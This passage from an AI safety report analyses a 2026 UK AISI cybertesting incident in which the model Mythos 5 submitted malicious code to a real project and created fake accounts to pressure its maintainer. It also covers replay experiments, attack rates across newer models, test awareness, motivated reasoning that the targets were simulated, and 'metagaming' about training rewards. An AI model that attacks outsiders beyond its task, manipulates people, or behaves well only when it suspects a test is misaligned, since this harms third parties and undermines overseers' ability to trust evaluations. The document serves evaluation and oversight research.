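By the formula above, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests for recognition alone to explain the fall in its rate from 13% to 0.4%. This assumes that its rate stayed at 13% in the tests it did not recognise and was zero in those it did. Recognising fewer tests could still have produced a large part of the reduction. The comparison was also between a model before and after training, so it does not separate the effect of the principles from that of the training method.

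### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and investigators found no real-world harm.

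Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives a figure of 10 of 122 runs (8%) for all the models in the exercise. These counts imply that the other models accounted for only one such run in 79, a difference the combined rate doesn't show.

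During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated parts of the exercise. If the model was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the session from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers corrected misleading words in that summary, such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the target.

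With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, either by preparing an attack or by attempting one. Adding a section that told it not to attack had a much larger effect, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

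An explicit prohibition therefore prevented far more violations than facts from which the model could have inferred the same limit. The remaining violations are hard to compare with disobedience to a user, because an instruction in a summary has less obvious authority than one from the developer or the user. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar point but still find the three attacks concerning.

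The replays also show why testers cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

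Here, the direct question and the long task are two contexts of the same case. A model that answered every question correctly but attacked every time in the long task would have an average accuracy of 50% and a group-level accuracy of zero. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

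The reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated included 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment, although it was 2026. Every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on with its task.

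Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Part of the imbalance may also come from the method, since a model that answers "simulated" more often has more chances to give bad reasons for that answer. Either way, the practical problem for oversight is that a model can have learned the rule against harming outsiders and still break it by reasoning its way to the conclusion that nobody in the scenario is an outsider.

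Anthropic also ran replays, and from one point in the transcript Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

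Real settings that looked like simulations had misled models before, which is the reverse of the usual worry about testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and evaluations, found no others as severe as those four.

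### What newer models did

The replays all started from one session, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 varied simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and a clearly stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main stated reason when it did not. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

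| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
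| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical barriers |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so its score may reflect limited ability more than compliance. Its 500 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.6% for the 100 scenarios, but they did not predict its behaviour in the replays of the original incident, where it often continued the attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the session length limit before the planned end.

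Opus 5.5 gave better reasons and refrained in the replays. The calculation above applies to its 300 runs, giving a bound of 1% if the runs count as independent and 3% if the three repeats of each scenario add no information. But Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved well in the replays partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test.

The same doubt applies to the other recent Anthropic models. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. AISI therefore does not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop.

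Test awareness could explain the whole difference only if Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. If it attacked in 60% of unrecognised tests, as Mythos 5 did overall, and never in recognised ones, it would need to recognise 99.5% of the tests to reach a rate of 0.3%. Better training therefore probably contributed, unless Mythos 5.1 recognised nearly every test without saying so. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted the idea.

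Results for Mythos 5.1 also depend heavily on the scenario. eWeek reports that it took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% and 0.3% figures are not directly comparable, because the two organisations may have counted different acts. Still, a tester who saw only the 0.3% figure would have judged the model far too favourably.

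GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% could instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats everything around it as fake may take actions that it would avoid in real use. Test awareness can therefore distort a result in either direction, depending on whether the model treats the situation as unreal or as a check on its behaviour.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a simulation would be a mistake, though. The attack was still outside the scope of Astra's task, and models sometimes mention simulations in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the environment as simulated in its reasoning.

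### Models that reason about their own training

A model may also reason about what its training rewards. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" in describing models that reasoned about the evaluation or training process. By the end of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an alignment test.

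Such reasoning does not always improve a model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI describes a case in which a model is tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions. The model correctly recognises that it is in an alignment test, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. Its violation rate would then be higher when it recognises the test than when it does not. Testers who correct for awareness therefore have to measure v_aware rather than assume it is zero.

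An agent that obeys an order to stop only because it expects training to reward stopping behaves the same in every graded session as one that respects the authority behind the order. A developer cannot tell the two apart by varying the training domains if the first agent correctly works out what each domain rewards. The difference would show only in a setting where the first agent expects no reward for stopping, and the developer can observe that setting only if the agent does not notice it is being graded.

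The tester can give each run separate labels for whether the model thought its surroundings were simulated, whether it suspected an alignment test, and what behaviour it expected the grader to reward. Runs whose reasoning is unclear need their own category. If most runs in a held-out family fall into that category, a low violation rate there is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it believes nobody is checking.
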